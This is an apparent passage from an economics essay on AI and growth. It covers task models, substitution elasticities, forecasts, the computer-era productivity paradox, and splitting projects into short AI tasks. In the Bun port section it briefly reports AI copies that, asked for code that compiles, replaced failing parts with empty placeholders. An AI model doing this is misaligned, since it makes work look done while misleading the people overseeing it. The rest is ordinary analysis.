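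They model each future under different assumptions about the last few tasks. If 3% of tasks stay human forever, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. Income can explode only once machines do essentially everything. In the slower future, these assumptions make no visible difference for 75 years, because the economy is still far from automating the last tasks. Limiting automation to short tasks would constrain growth much sooner, because people would still do perhaps 40% to 80% of the work they do now.

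Jones and Tonetti's list of tasks likely to stay human for decades includes rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom, helping a dementia patient through a confused night and negotiating a delicate business deal. Only the negotiation clearly has slow feedback. The other three are physical or personal work, and an inspector can check the wiring the same day. Their weak links therefore differ from those in the hypothetical, although they slow growth in the same way.

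In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), an essay for a wider audience, Jones says it is quite possible that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, but he expects weak links to delay the large gains. For example, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) uses the essay to support a forecast of little extra growth in that time.

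### Forecasts for the next decade

Many economists' forecasts use a simpler rule than the task model. They multiply the saving on each task by that task's share of all spending, then add up the results to approximate the gain in productivity. Korinek and colleagues give an example for 2030 in which labor accounts for 60% of spending, AI affects 30% of human tasks, people use it for 40% of the instances of those tasks, and it cuts the cost by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, or about 36%. The gain is then 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%.

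Daron Acemoglu introduced this approach to AI forecasting in 2024. According to Jones and Tonetti, he found that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, or under 1% in total. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over the decade. The results can differ this much because each is the product of several uncertain numbers, so modest changes in each one multiply together. σ can't explain the difference, because it drops out of the calculation for small changes.

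For large changes, σ matters again. Korinek and colleagues solve a full task model with σ set to 0.5. They present three scenarios but don't assign probabilities to them.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tasks AI can affect by 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Instances of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in the cost of each instance | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI's instances done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
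| GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does 50% × 60%, or 30%, of the economy's human work, which matches the middle estimate of what short-task AI could take over. GDP is 32% higher rather than double, mostly because AI still costs nearly half as much as a person and capital is scarce. Growth still reaches 15%, because AI's share of the work goes from about 1% to 30% in three and a half years. This rapid change also raises unemployment to 12%, since displaced office workers struggle to become electricians or nurses. The model ends in 2030, so it doesn't cover what happens afterward.

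Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI's abilities and uses and put their answers into the model. The median result was growth of 5.3% in the year to 2030, close to the substantial scenario. The economists who read a draft disagreed more widely. According to the public version, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some thought the extreme scenario was only a thought experiment, others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data, and more than one thought the model gave too little weight to faster technological progress.

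Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively but still expect single-digit economic growth. They call 4% to 5% a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. That would roughly double income in 15 years, while the usual 2% would raise it by about 35%, so their baseline implies that AI would make income about 1.5 times as high as it would otherwise be. That is nearly the maximum gain for the low estimate at σ = 0.5.

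Moll and Imas point out that a standard undergraduate growth model can easily produce explosive growth, because automation replaces scarce labor with capital that firms can keep adding. They object that in a real economy several conditions would have to hold at once: automation must be fast and reach everything, people must keep spending heavily on what AI produces, firms must expect enough buyers to invest, AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value, and AI must automate research. The spending condition is the weak-link argument from the buyer's side, since with σ below 1 a product that gets cheaper takes up a shrinking share of people's budgets. AI that automates only short tasks would fail the first condition by definition. Moll and Imas have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033, a threshold well above their own baseline.

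Another way to forecast is to work backward from company spending. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, planned about twice that for 2026, and would risk bankruptcy if profits didn't grow to match. The spending makes sense if the firms expect productivity in the AI sector to rise about 2.7-fold. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* estimates that this would raise GDP by 5 to 58 percentage points by 2030, and treats 5 as the most useful benchmark because the higher figures assume further booms. These estimates rest on what executives believe, and executives have overbuilt before.

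Technologists generally forecast much more growth than economists do. In *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), Tom Cunningham collects predictions from both groups. In one of the mid-range predictions, AI would make office and professional work, which makes up 60% of the economy, 30% more productive. That would raise output by 18% over a decade, and faster innovation would add another percentage point a year indefinitely. At the high end, *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* cites Elon Musk's prediction of double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months.

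### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that AI able to broadly replace human labor could plausibly make economic growth about ten times faster. An AI workforce can grow much faster than a human one, since companies can build more chips and run more copies. More workers produce more output and ideas, which make it possible to add still more workers. Automating many tasks over a short period would also raise growth temporarily. They consider nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules out growth this fast.

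The first part of this argument doesn't apply to short-task AI, which cannot replace labor broadly. A billion extra copies would all do tasks that are already plentiful. The burst from rapid automation does apply, and it can be large. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, which discusses the group's economic simulation GATE, reports that growth may exceed 20% a year when AI does only 30% of useful tasks. For growth above 30%, AI must do about 50% to 70% of them.

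These results are consistent with a ceiling of 2 for a 30% share because the two describe different situations. In the simulation, the economy passes 30% on the way to full automation, and growth at that point depends on how fast automation is advancing. In the ceiling formula, nearly free AI adds about *x*/(1 − σ) to the yearly growth rate, where *x* is the fraction of the remaining human work that AI takes over each year. Reaching 20% growth requires *x* of about 7.6% a year at σ = 0.5, or 10.7% at σ = 0.3. That is roughly four and a half or six times the 1.7% that Jones and Tonetti estimate for US business since 1950. Their estimate for computer manufacturing, the fastest industry they studied, is 4.2%. AI could spread faster than earlier machines did, but if it stopped at short tasks, *x* would fall to zero once it had taken over all of them, and the extra growth would end.

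Other critics think that Jones and Tonetti put the weak links in the wrong place. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because general-purpose robots will match typical workers around 2030. On this view, σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links are things like energy rather than people. That may be a fair objection to a forecast for all of AI, but it applies to short-task AI only where the human work is physical and quick to check, such as making hotel beds and the warehouse jobs missing from the automated share.

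Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, does not dispute the value of σ either. He objects that innovation in the model improves all tasks alike, while real companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. He suggests modeling AI as a stock of digital workers that grows with investment. He also doubts that a machine does either all of a task or none of it, since AI might make people better at the bottleneck tasks. This last point matters most here because output in the ceiling formula is proportional to how productive people are at the work they keep. If AI's analysis helped managers do their long-horizon work 20% better, the ceiling would rise by 20% at any α or σ. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them into a model.

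Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, questions whether all the remaining work is a weak link. He separates bottleneck work, which growth cannot continue without, from supplementary work, which people may value but which doesn't limit how much else the economy produces. If live music never gets more productive, there will be fewer concerts than people might like, but factories can keep running. A single σ for all tasks doesn't capture this difference. For short-task AI, the important question is whether strategy and management are bottlenecks. They look more like bottlenecks than concerts do, since nearly every firm needs somebody to decide what it should make.

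### How much depends on σ

Nobody has measured substitution between short-horizon tasks and long ones, so the models use values of σ based on estimates of other kinds of substitution. Jones and Tonetti start from studies of how easily firms replace labor with capital. A review of many such studies gives an average of 0.3, and two recent papers estimate 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits for σ, because firms replacing workers with machines can also change which tasks machines do. They see more support for a low σ in computers' share of US business income, which has fallen from 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000 while computing power grew enormously. Korinek and colleagues take their 0.5 from a study of three broad groups of occupations, and acknowledge that estimates range from below 1 to above it.

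If σ is 0.5, growth accounting with Jones and Tonetti's data implies that people's skill at their tasks, combined with all other sources of productivity growth, has declined by at least 0.9% a year since 1950. This is hard to believe, so either σ is lower than 0.5 or machines have taken over tasks more slowly than the AI system judged. A σ of 0.61 would make the problem worse.

Within one company, σ between the two kinds of work is probably close to zero, because excellent slides can't make up for choosing the wrong customers. It should be higher across the whole economy, because buyers can shift toward products that need little strategy, such as routine legal documents. A reasonable range for σ is therefore 0.3 to 0.5, with 0.61 as a generous case.

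The next table shows how long total growth could stay at 20% a year under each ceiling if AI were nearly free, displaced workers moved to other work immediately and capital kept up.

| Automated share | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 years | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| 60% | 6.0 | 8.6 | 12 | 15 |

Over this range the automated share matters more than σ. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.61 lengthens the boom by about 80% in every row, while moving from the low share to the high one makes it four times as long. But the ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1. At 0.75, it is 4 times for a 30% share and 39 times for a 60% share, and at 1 there is no ceiling. The estimates above of substitution between capital and labor are all below 0.75, but some of those between occupations exceed 1.

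## Comparing the estimate with the spread of computers since 1970

The ceilings above depend on a value of σ that nobody has measured for this kind of work, so it helps to check them against a case where machines took over many short tasks. From about 1970, computers took over arithmetic, filing and most routine clerical work, and hardly anyone now adds up a payroll by hand. These were short-horizon tasks, since a clerk could see the same day whether the payroll balanced. The people who had done them moved to other work, and people kept doing strategy, negotiation and management, as in the hypothetical.

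### A boom that came late and ended early

No other product has fallen in price as fast for as long as computing has. Jones says he carries about 100 million times as many transistors in his pocket as he would have in the early 1970s, an increase of roughly 40% a year for half a century. But US productivity growth slowed sharply in the 1970s and stayed slow as computers moved into offices. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and economists have since called this mismatch the productivity paradox.

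Computers did eventually bring productivity gains. In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey writes that output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, the only burst of fast growth since the 1970s. Economists usually date this burst from about 1995 to 2004. Growth then fell back to between 1% and 1.5% a year, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025).

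Nine years of 3% growth instead of 1.5% leave output per hour about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been. If normal growth is 2%, which is nearer the long-run average, the gain is only 9%. Both figures represent a small, one-time rise in the level of output, as the task model predicts. If σ is between 0.3 and 0.5, a maximum gain of 14% would come from automating 6% to 9% of all work.

The true contribution of computers may be larger, because nobody knows how fast productivity would have grown without them. Jones suggests that inventions such as electricity and semiconductors may have kept growth from slowing, and so never showed up as an acceleration. If computers added half a percentage point a year to growth for fifty years, output would now be 28% higher than without them. That is twice the gain from the surge, but still far from transformative by Cotra's standard.

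### Why the gain was late and small

One explanation is that computers raised productivity all along but the statistics missed it. Statisticians struggle to value a better spreadsheet or a free search engine, and in many services they infer output from revenue, so a falling price can look like falling output. However, this can't explain much of the pattern, because mismeasurement would have had to be bad until 1995, improve for nine years and then get worse again. Free digital products did multiply after 2004, but researchers at McKinsey put mismeasurement's share of the slowdown in productivity growth at 10% at most.

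Another explanation is that computers were too small a part of the economy to matter. An industry's direct contribution to growth is roughly its share of income multiplied by its growth rate. Since the mid-1980s, information technology has made up about 3% to 4.5% of US value added. At a 4% share, computing output has to grow by 25% a year to add one percentage point to the economy's growth. So there was good reason not to expect much from computers in 1987. But the small share doesn't explain the surge unless growth in computing output sped up in the mid-1990s and slowed afterward. The calculation also leaves out any effect computers had on the firms that used them.

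The economic historian Paul David offered a third explanation in 1990, based on electricity. US industry began to electrify in the 1880s, but productivity statistics showed no clear gain until the 1920s. A steam-powered factory drove all its machines from one central shaft, so managers had to place the machines wherever the shaft could reach. Replacing the steam engine with an electric motor saved a little fuel. The large gains came once each machine had its own motor and owners could lay out the factory to suit the flow of work, which often required a new building.

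In 2021, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed a theory of measurement they called the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm with 100 workers produces 100 units a year. For two years, ten of the workers redesign the warehouse, write software and train everybody else. Output falls to 90 units while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten workers have made something valuable that statisticians don't count as output. In the third year, all 100 return to ordinary work and the new system lets them produce 120 units. Measured total factor productivity now rises by too much, because statisticians count the workers as an input but not the new system. If many firms do this at once, the statistics first understate national productivity and later overstate it.

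Some of the early dip is also a real loss. A speech reprinted in World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?* cites evidence that manufacturers lose productivity soon after adopting a new technology because adjusting is costly. It also cites evidence that those who persist make larger gains later.

Studies of individual firms support the idea of a delay. Timothy Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that large US companies benefited from computers mainly when they also reorganized work, for instance by letting teams make more of their own decisions, and employed more skilled people. Companies that bought computers without reorganizing benefited much less. Well-run companies may have been better at both using computers and reorganizing, so the studies can't prove that reorganizing caused the gain. But the national pattern fits that explanation. According to an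 early-2026 article in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, much of the 1990s revival came from retailers, who used computers to change how they moved and stocked goods.

A delay explains why the surge came late, but not why it ended after nine years. Weak links explain the ending, since making arithmetic and record-keeping cheaper added little once they were nearly free. The falling share of income going to computers since 2000 supports this explanation. Together, delay and weak links account for the surge's timing, modest size and end, and both would apply to short-task AI.

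### What AI has added so far

AI has produced clear gains in single tasks, and the best-known evidence comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant. The Decoder's *Why AI productivity gets lost between benchmarks and the balance sheet* reports that agents resolved 14% to 15% more issues per hour, with the largest gains among less experienced workers. Frey adds that the most experienced agents benefited little. He attributes the average gain partly to standardized work with easily judged results, and partly to the tool spreading good agents' habits to beginners. The work is similar to that in the hypothetical, but the assistant helped people answer customers and did not replace them. A 14% rise in issues resolved per hour saves about 12% of the agents' time, whereas the hypothetical would hand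 nearly all routine tickets to AI.

Results in other jobs vary widely. In an early test of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, programmers finished one well-defined task 56% faster. Across field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, developers completed about 26% more tasks. METR found in 2025 that experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI on familiar projects, but its February 2026 data pointed toward a speed-up. METR warned that developers who gain most from AI are unlikely to join a control group that has to work without it.

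The results of an experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 companies are closer to what the weak-link argument predicts. The Decoder reports that active users spent roughly two hours a week less on email. The researchers found no clear sign that the time went into other tasks or that anyone reorganized work around it. For the product manager, the same result would mean a more pleasant week but no additional products.

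AI's effect on the economy depends on how much people use it. Fruits and Stout (2026) note in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* that nearly 40% of US adults under 65 used generative AI tools by late 2024, a faster uptake than personal computers or the internet had at a comparable stage. According to the Mint article, 41% of workers used AI at work by November 2025. But AI was involved in only 5.7% of all working hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024. If it makes those hours 15% to 30% more productive, as a review of studies found, the increase of 1.6 percentage points adds 0.24 to 0.48 points to productivity growth. According to the article, this estimate is almost certainly too high because it assumes that workers make good use of all the time they save.

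The total effect is therefore still small. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Fed study* that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that generative AI had raised productivity by 1.1% between 2022 and late 2024, about a twelfth of the computer surge calculated above.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), on the staff of the Federal Reserve Board, review the evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity growth probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The economists still think large and lasting productivity effects are likely in the future.

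Productivity growth looks healthy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that output per hour in US business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). Quarterly figures are noisy, and growth over the whole year was 2.1%. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The quarterly figure may well rise, because the government later revised GDP growth for the same quarter from 3.4% to 4.3% (RTTNews, *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3*, 2026).

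How much of this is due to AI is a matter of dispute. If AI were responsible, the industries that use it most should be pulling ahead:

- Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that industries with more AI users tend to grow faster. AI use explains 19% of the variation in industries' productivity growth, but under 3% of the variation in how much each industry's contribution to national growth changed. For example, manufacturing's contribution rose more than that of the information industry, which uses more AI.
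- Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, sort industries by how exposed their work is to AI. The most exposed group grows fastest, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady over time, which suggests that gains on tasks are not adding up.
- Keynes, in *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?*, describes a more hopeful result from the St. Louis Fed. Industries whose workers report saving the most time with AI have sped up the most relative to their own trend before the pandemic.

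The last of the three comparisons is the best designed for this purpose because it removes differences between industries that existed before AI. But it relies on workers' own estimates of the time they save. AI has probably had a small effect in a few industries, and other causes probably explain most of the national pickup.

That would be consistent with the early part of a J-curve, but also with a technology that never has a large effect, and four years of data can't distinguish the two. About 95% of what executives say about AI and productivity on earnings calls concerns future gains, and Lichtenberg reports that this share has not changed since 2023. If the gains had begun to arrive, the share would probably have fallen.

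### Where the comparison breaks down

AI can be used for much more work than computers could. A programmer had to write down the rules for a task before a computer could do it, which worked for payroll but not for most writing, customer service and analysis. Language models do these tasks without explicit rules. Even the low estimate of the automated share for short-task AI is 20%, more than twice the 6% to 9% that would account for the computer surge.

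AI may also spread faster than computers did, though the headline adoption figures exaggerate the difference. Computers produced large gains only when firms redesigned work around them, and redesigning a claims department around a chatbot takes years, even though opening one takes a minute. Aakash Kalyani, one of the St. Louis economists, told Lichtenberg that technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread across regions, occupations and firms. He said that shortening AI's lag to three to five years "would be a huge change" from precedent.

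AI is easier to pay for than computers were. Investment in equipment was central to the 1990s revival, but in a survey by Federal Reserve economists, summarized in Patria.cz's *AI má jiný investiční cyklus, než předchozí technologie*, more capital per worker accounts for only about 15% of the short-run gains that firms attribute to AI. Most firms rent AI by subscription, so they can start without a large purchase. AI can also do some of the reorganizing that delayed earlier technologies. The speech in World Commerce Review describes the Federal Reserve using it to translate old code and move systems to the cloud.

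The need to check AI's output, by contrast, reduces its gains relative to those of computers. A spreadsheet can pass on a wrong number that somebody typed in, but its arithmetic is right. AI can produce a convincing citation to a legal case that doesn't exist, so a person who is accountable for the result has to check it. Frey calls this a verification tax and expects it to keep AI's gains below those of computers. His argument is strongest for work whose errors stay hidden for a long time, which people would still do in the hypothetical. Short-horizon tasks need less checking, but the time it takes still limits how many AI agents one person can direct.

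### The size of gain to expect

The spread of computers shows that a level gain can take decades to arrive, so the time firms need to absorb short-task AI matters as much as its ceiling. The table spreads the ceilings for σ between 0.3 and 0.5 over nine years, the length of the computer surge, and over 25 years, the middle of Kalyani's range. The first row does the same for the 14% gain from computers.

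| | Total gain | Extra growth a year, over 9 years | Extra growth a year, over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer surge | 1.14 times | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Short-task AI, low share (20%) | 1.4 to 1.6 | 3.6 to 5.1 | 1.3 to 1.8 |
| Short-task AI, middle share (30%) | 1.7 to 2.0 | 5.8 to 8.2 | 2.1 to 2.9 |
| Short-task AI, high share (60%) | 3.7 to 6.3 | 16 to 23 | 5.4 to 7.6 |

If AI spread like earlier technologies and ordinary growth were 3%, the middle share would mean total growth of 5% to 6% a year. The nine-year column is too favorable to AI, because the computer surge came after firms had already spent a quarter of a century buying computers and learning to use them.

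The rows for AI also assume that the economy reaches its ceiling, which it may not have done with computers. If calculation, filing and retyping took up a tenth of working time in 1970, which is only a guess, the ceiling would have been a gain of 16% to 23%, but the gain in the surge was 9% to 14%. It may have fallen short partly because some firms never reorganized.

The spread of computers since 1970 therefore makes the slower column more likely. For the middle share, a reasonable central expectation is two to three extra percentage points of growth a year for about 25 years. The fast case, six to eight extra points a year for about a decade, would require firms to reorganize much sooner than they did for computers. It would be the largest acceleration in modern US history, but growth would still be about half the threshold for explosive growth.

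## Reorganizing long projects into short tasks

The firms that reorganized work gained the most from computers. With short-task AI, firms could reorganize further by cutting long projects into pieces that someone can check the same day and giving those pieces to AI. That would raise the automated share of work hours, because hours now spent on long projects would be spent on short tasks.

People divided work this way long before computers. Adam Smith began *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a pin factory where one man draws out the wire, another straightens it and a third cuts it. Together they make far more pins than they would if each man made whole ones. In 1832 Charles Babbage gave another reason to divide work, one that matters more for AI. If one craftsman makes the whole pin, the owner has to pay him for the skill the hardest step requires, even while he does the easiest. Splitting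 the work lets the owner pay only for the skill each step needs. In the same way, a firm that splits a project can give AI the steps it does well and pay people only for the rest.

Babbage thought the principle applied to mental work too. His example was the French engineer Gaspard de Prony, who had to produce an enormous set of mathematical tables in the 1790s. A few leading mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into long series of additions and subtractions, and a much larger third group did the sums. Most people in the third group knew little other arithmetic, and none needed to understand logarithms. The second group could check the results without redoing the work.

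### How to split a project

The product manager's settings page shows what the procedure involves:

1. **Write a specification.** Customers must be able to change their language, choose when a daily summary email arrives and close their account.
2. **Split the work.** One worker builds the page, another builds the program that stores customers' choices, and a third builds the program that sends the emails.
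3. **Define an interface and a test for each piece.** An interface is the agreed form in which pieces exchange information. Here the page sends a customer number, the name of a setting and its new value, and the storage program answers "saved" or reports an error. To test the storage program, somebody sends it a thousand changes and looks up whether it kept them all.
4. **Pass on the state of the work.** Whoever takes over a half-finished piece needs a written record of what works, what failed and what to do next.
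5. **Merge the pieces** and test them together.

The first three steps require judgment, and mistakes in them can take a long time to notice. For example, every piece of a settings page can pass its test even if no customer wants the page.

Some work needs much less preparation. Karnofsky points out that an AI that can read an unfinished essay and write a good next sentence can produce a long essay by repeating that step, even if nobody trained it on whole essays. But each sentence builds on the ones before it, so an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

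### Keeping a long chain of steps reliable

If a worker gets each step right 99% of the time and the project needs 100 steps in a row, the chance of getting all 100 right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

Checking the work after each step prevents most of the failures caused by accumulated errors. Suppose a test catches nine out of ten errors, never rejects good work, and sends faulty steps back for another try. The error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and all 100 steps succeed about 90% of the time. A test that catches 99% of errors raises that to about 99%. The worker doesn't have to improve, and only about one step in a hundred needs redoing.

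When no test exists, several workers can do the same step and vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER that does this with large language models (LLMs). It keeps asking for answers to a step until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer, which is the worst case, then a project of *s* steps succeeds with probability

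$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

The table applies this formula to workers who are right 99% of the time.

| Lead needed to win the vote | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 37% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 2 | 99% | 36% | Almost 0 |
| 3 | 99.99% | 99% | 36% |
| 4 | Over 99.99% | 99.99% | 99% |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote allows a project about a hundred times as long. With a required lead of four votes, a million-step project needs only about four answers per step to be reliable.

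The pieces have to be small for this to work. If each worker did 100 steps before the vote, the paper's formulas imply that the project would cost about 2.7 times as much as with a vote at every step. With 1,000 steps per worker, it would cost about 23,000 times as much, because almost every attempt would contain an error.

The team tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Leading models that tried to write out the whole solution at once could handle five or six disks but failed almost every time with more. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, MAKER used fresh copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, and gave them only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. Each copy returned the next move and the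 new position, and MAKER accepted an answer once it led by three votes. The system made every move correctly.

Voting fails when workers tend to make the same mistake. If one step in 10,000 had a wrong answer that was more popular than the right one, a million-step project would contain 100 such steps, and more votes would make those errors more certain. MAKER removed some shared errors by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since confused answers often have these features. Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of voting. A vote among ten copies of the same model might be little better than one opinion on the product manager's decision to stop pursuing small customers.

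The puzzle was also unusually easy to split. Every step had a single right answer, and Meyerson and colleagues wrote the strategy into each request. They tested only what they call *execution* (following a plan), not *insight* (finding one). In a preliminary trial, copies of the model also split up large multiplications themselves, voting on how to do it, and the team calls the results promising.

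### People working ten minutes at a time

Ought, a research organization, studied whether people can split up harder thinking through *factored cognition*, the idea of solving a complex problem through small sub-problems that make sense on their own. Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes trials in late 2018 in which 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on mathematical puzzles. Each puzzle required a short program and would take one programmer 20 to 90 minutes to solve alone. Each player had ten minutes, then left the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had never seen the problem.

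The players started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which is about as long as one person would have needed. The comparison is rough because the effort was spread unevenly, and only 25 of the problems had more than five players. The longest relay involved 41 people and failed, probably because one wrong line of code was still there when the last player took over, since ten minutes was too short to understand the program well enough to find the mistake.

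One player described spending all ten minutes reading a ten-page document with no clear next step. The same player did best when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in relay than alone, and think practice might help. The trials are also a poor guide to AI, which can read ten pages in seconds.

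Crowd work, in which firms or researchers hire strangers online for small jobs, offers a second set of human experiments. Kittur and colleagues (2011) built a system called CrowdForge that produced short encyclopedia articles. One worker wrote an outline, several others each collected facts for one heading, and another turned the facts into a paragraph. Readers rated these articles higher than articles by individual workers. An encyclopedia article suits this method because everyone knows beforehand what it should contain.

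*No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine, 2017) studied crowd teams that built websites by following fixed workflows. The workflows helped people coordinate, but often stopped them from changing the plan when they learned something new. A designer who found out halfway through that the client needed something different had no step in which to act on it. De Prony's tables avoided this problem because the sums done by the lowest level of workers could not reveal that the mathematicians had picked the wrong formula.

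Some of the same researchers then tried *flash organizations*, temporary companies of online freelancers with job titles, teams and managers who could change the structure as the work went on. These groups made more open-ended products, including an app for ambulance crews and a card game. Workers with narrow roles could contribute to long projects, but the people coordinating them kept revising the goals, a kind of work the hypothetical leaves to people.

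### Translating Bun in eleven days

The most striking AI example so far is the rewriting of Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents some common memory errors. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Sumner, who created Bun, describes the project in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) and thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do it.

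He spent about three hours working out with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the procedure on three files before starting on the rest. One copy of Claude translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. At the peak, 64 copies worked at once. After the first pass nothing ran, and the compiler, which turns source code into a form a computer can run, listed about 16,000 errors. Copies of Claude worked through those errors, and then through the failures in Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks. After eleven days every test passed on all six platforms that Bun supports.

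The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. If an engineer works 2,000 hours a year, that is $27.50 for each hour of engineering it replaced, not counting Sumner's own time. He watched the work for most of the eleven days, and some of the problems he caught would have ruined the project. Copies of Claude overwrote each other's files within two minutes of the start. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, they replaced the parts that had errors with empty placeholders.

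Two conditions made the port possible, and few long projects have both. The old program served as a complete specification, and the tests did not depend on the language it was written in, so they worked equally well on the new version. Sumner's account is not independent, because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model. Willison (2026), a programmer who examined his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool, found evidence that it already contains the new version, so Anthropic probably relies on the result.

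Forecasters disagree about how to interpret such projects. One could say that AI now has a time horizon of months or years on software that tests can check, since people would need that long to write it. The opposing argument is that such projects never required a long horizon. Suppose a company had a large supply of programmers, each of whom left for good after *T* hours. The horizon a project requires is the shortest *T* at which the company could still finish it. Total labor needs a limit, perhaps 100 times the normal amount, because otherwise somebody would eventually stumble on the answer.

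The Bun port fits the opposing argument better. Three engineer-years spread over 1,448 files is about four hours per file, including all the debugging. Some problems crossed many files and would have taken longer, so *T* for the whole port may be a few days. The port is therefore little evidence of whether AI could do a year's work that nobody can split, such as designing Bun.

On this view, however, an AI with a modest time horizon is more useful than METR's figures suggest. If it could match a relay of people who each work on a project for a week and then hand it on, it could complete many projects that no single person could finish in a week. Such a relay wastes effort, because each new person has to read the notes and some redo earlier work. But if an hour of AI labor costs a hundredth as much as an hour of human labor, a relay that needs 20 times as many hours still costs only a fifth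 as much.

### Choosing which steps to automate together

Once a firm has split a project, it must decide which pieces to give to AI and where people should check the results. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the order of the steps matters as much as how well AI does each one. In the paper's model, a job is a sequence of necessary steps. A person can do a step by hand, check AI's work on it, or let AI use its output in its next step without a check. The paper calls a run of AI steps with a single human check at the end a *chain*.

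Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI does each of the three middle steps correctly 90% of the time, and that checking a result takes 30 minutes whether AI did one step or three. If the data scientist checks each step and has AI redo the failures, checking takes 100 minutes on average. If the data scientist checks only the report and has AI redo all three steps when it is wrong, checking takes 41 minutes on average, even though AI gets all three steps right only 73% of the time.

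Now suppose the data scientist could build the analysis by hand in 25 minutes, less than the 33 minutes needed to get one checked step from AI. The firm should still give the analysis to AI, because doing it by hand breaks the chain. The fetching and the drafting would then need separate checks, for a total of 92 minutes. Using AI for the analysis would save time even if AI got that step right only half the time. This assumes that the data scientist can tell from the report that something went wrong earlier. If AI fetched last year's data by mistake, the error might not show in a polished report.

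The gain therefore depends on where the automatable steps fall in the job. In the same example, if AI can do five of a job's ten steps, checking them takes 167 minutes when they alternate with steps for people, but about 51 minutes when they are consecutive.

In the model, better AI can have little effect for a while and then a large one. In the three-step example, checking every step separately is quickest when AI's success rate per step is below 50%. A single chain of all three steps becomes quickest at about 62%. As AI improves, firms would switch arrangements in jumps, which is one possible cause of a productivity J-curve.

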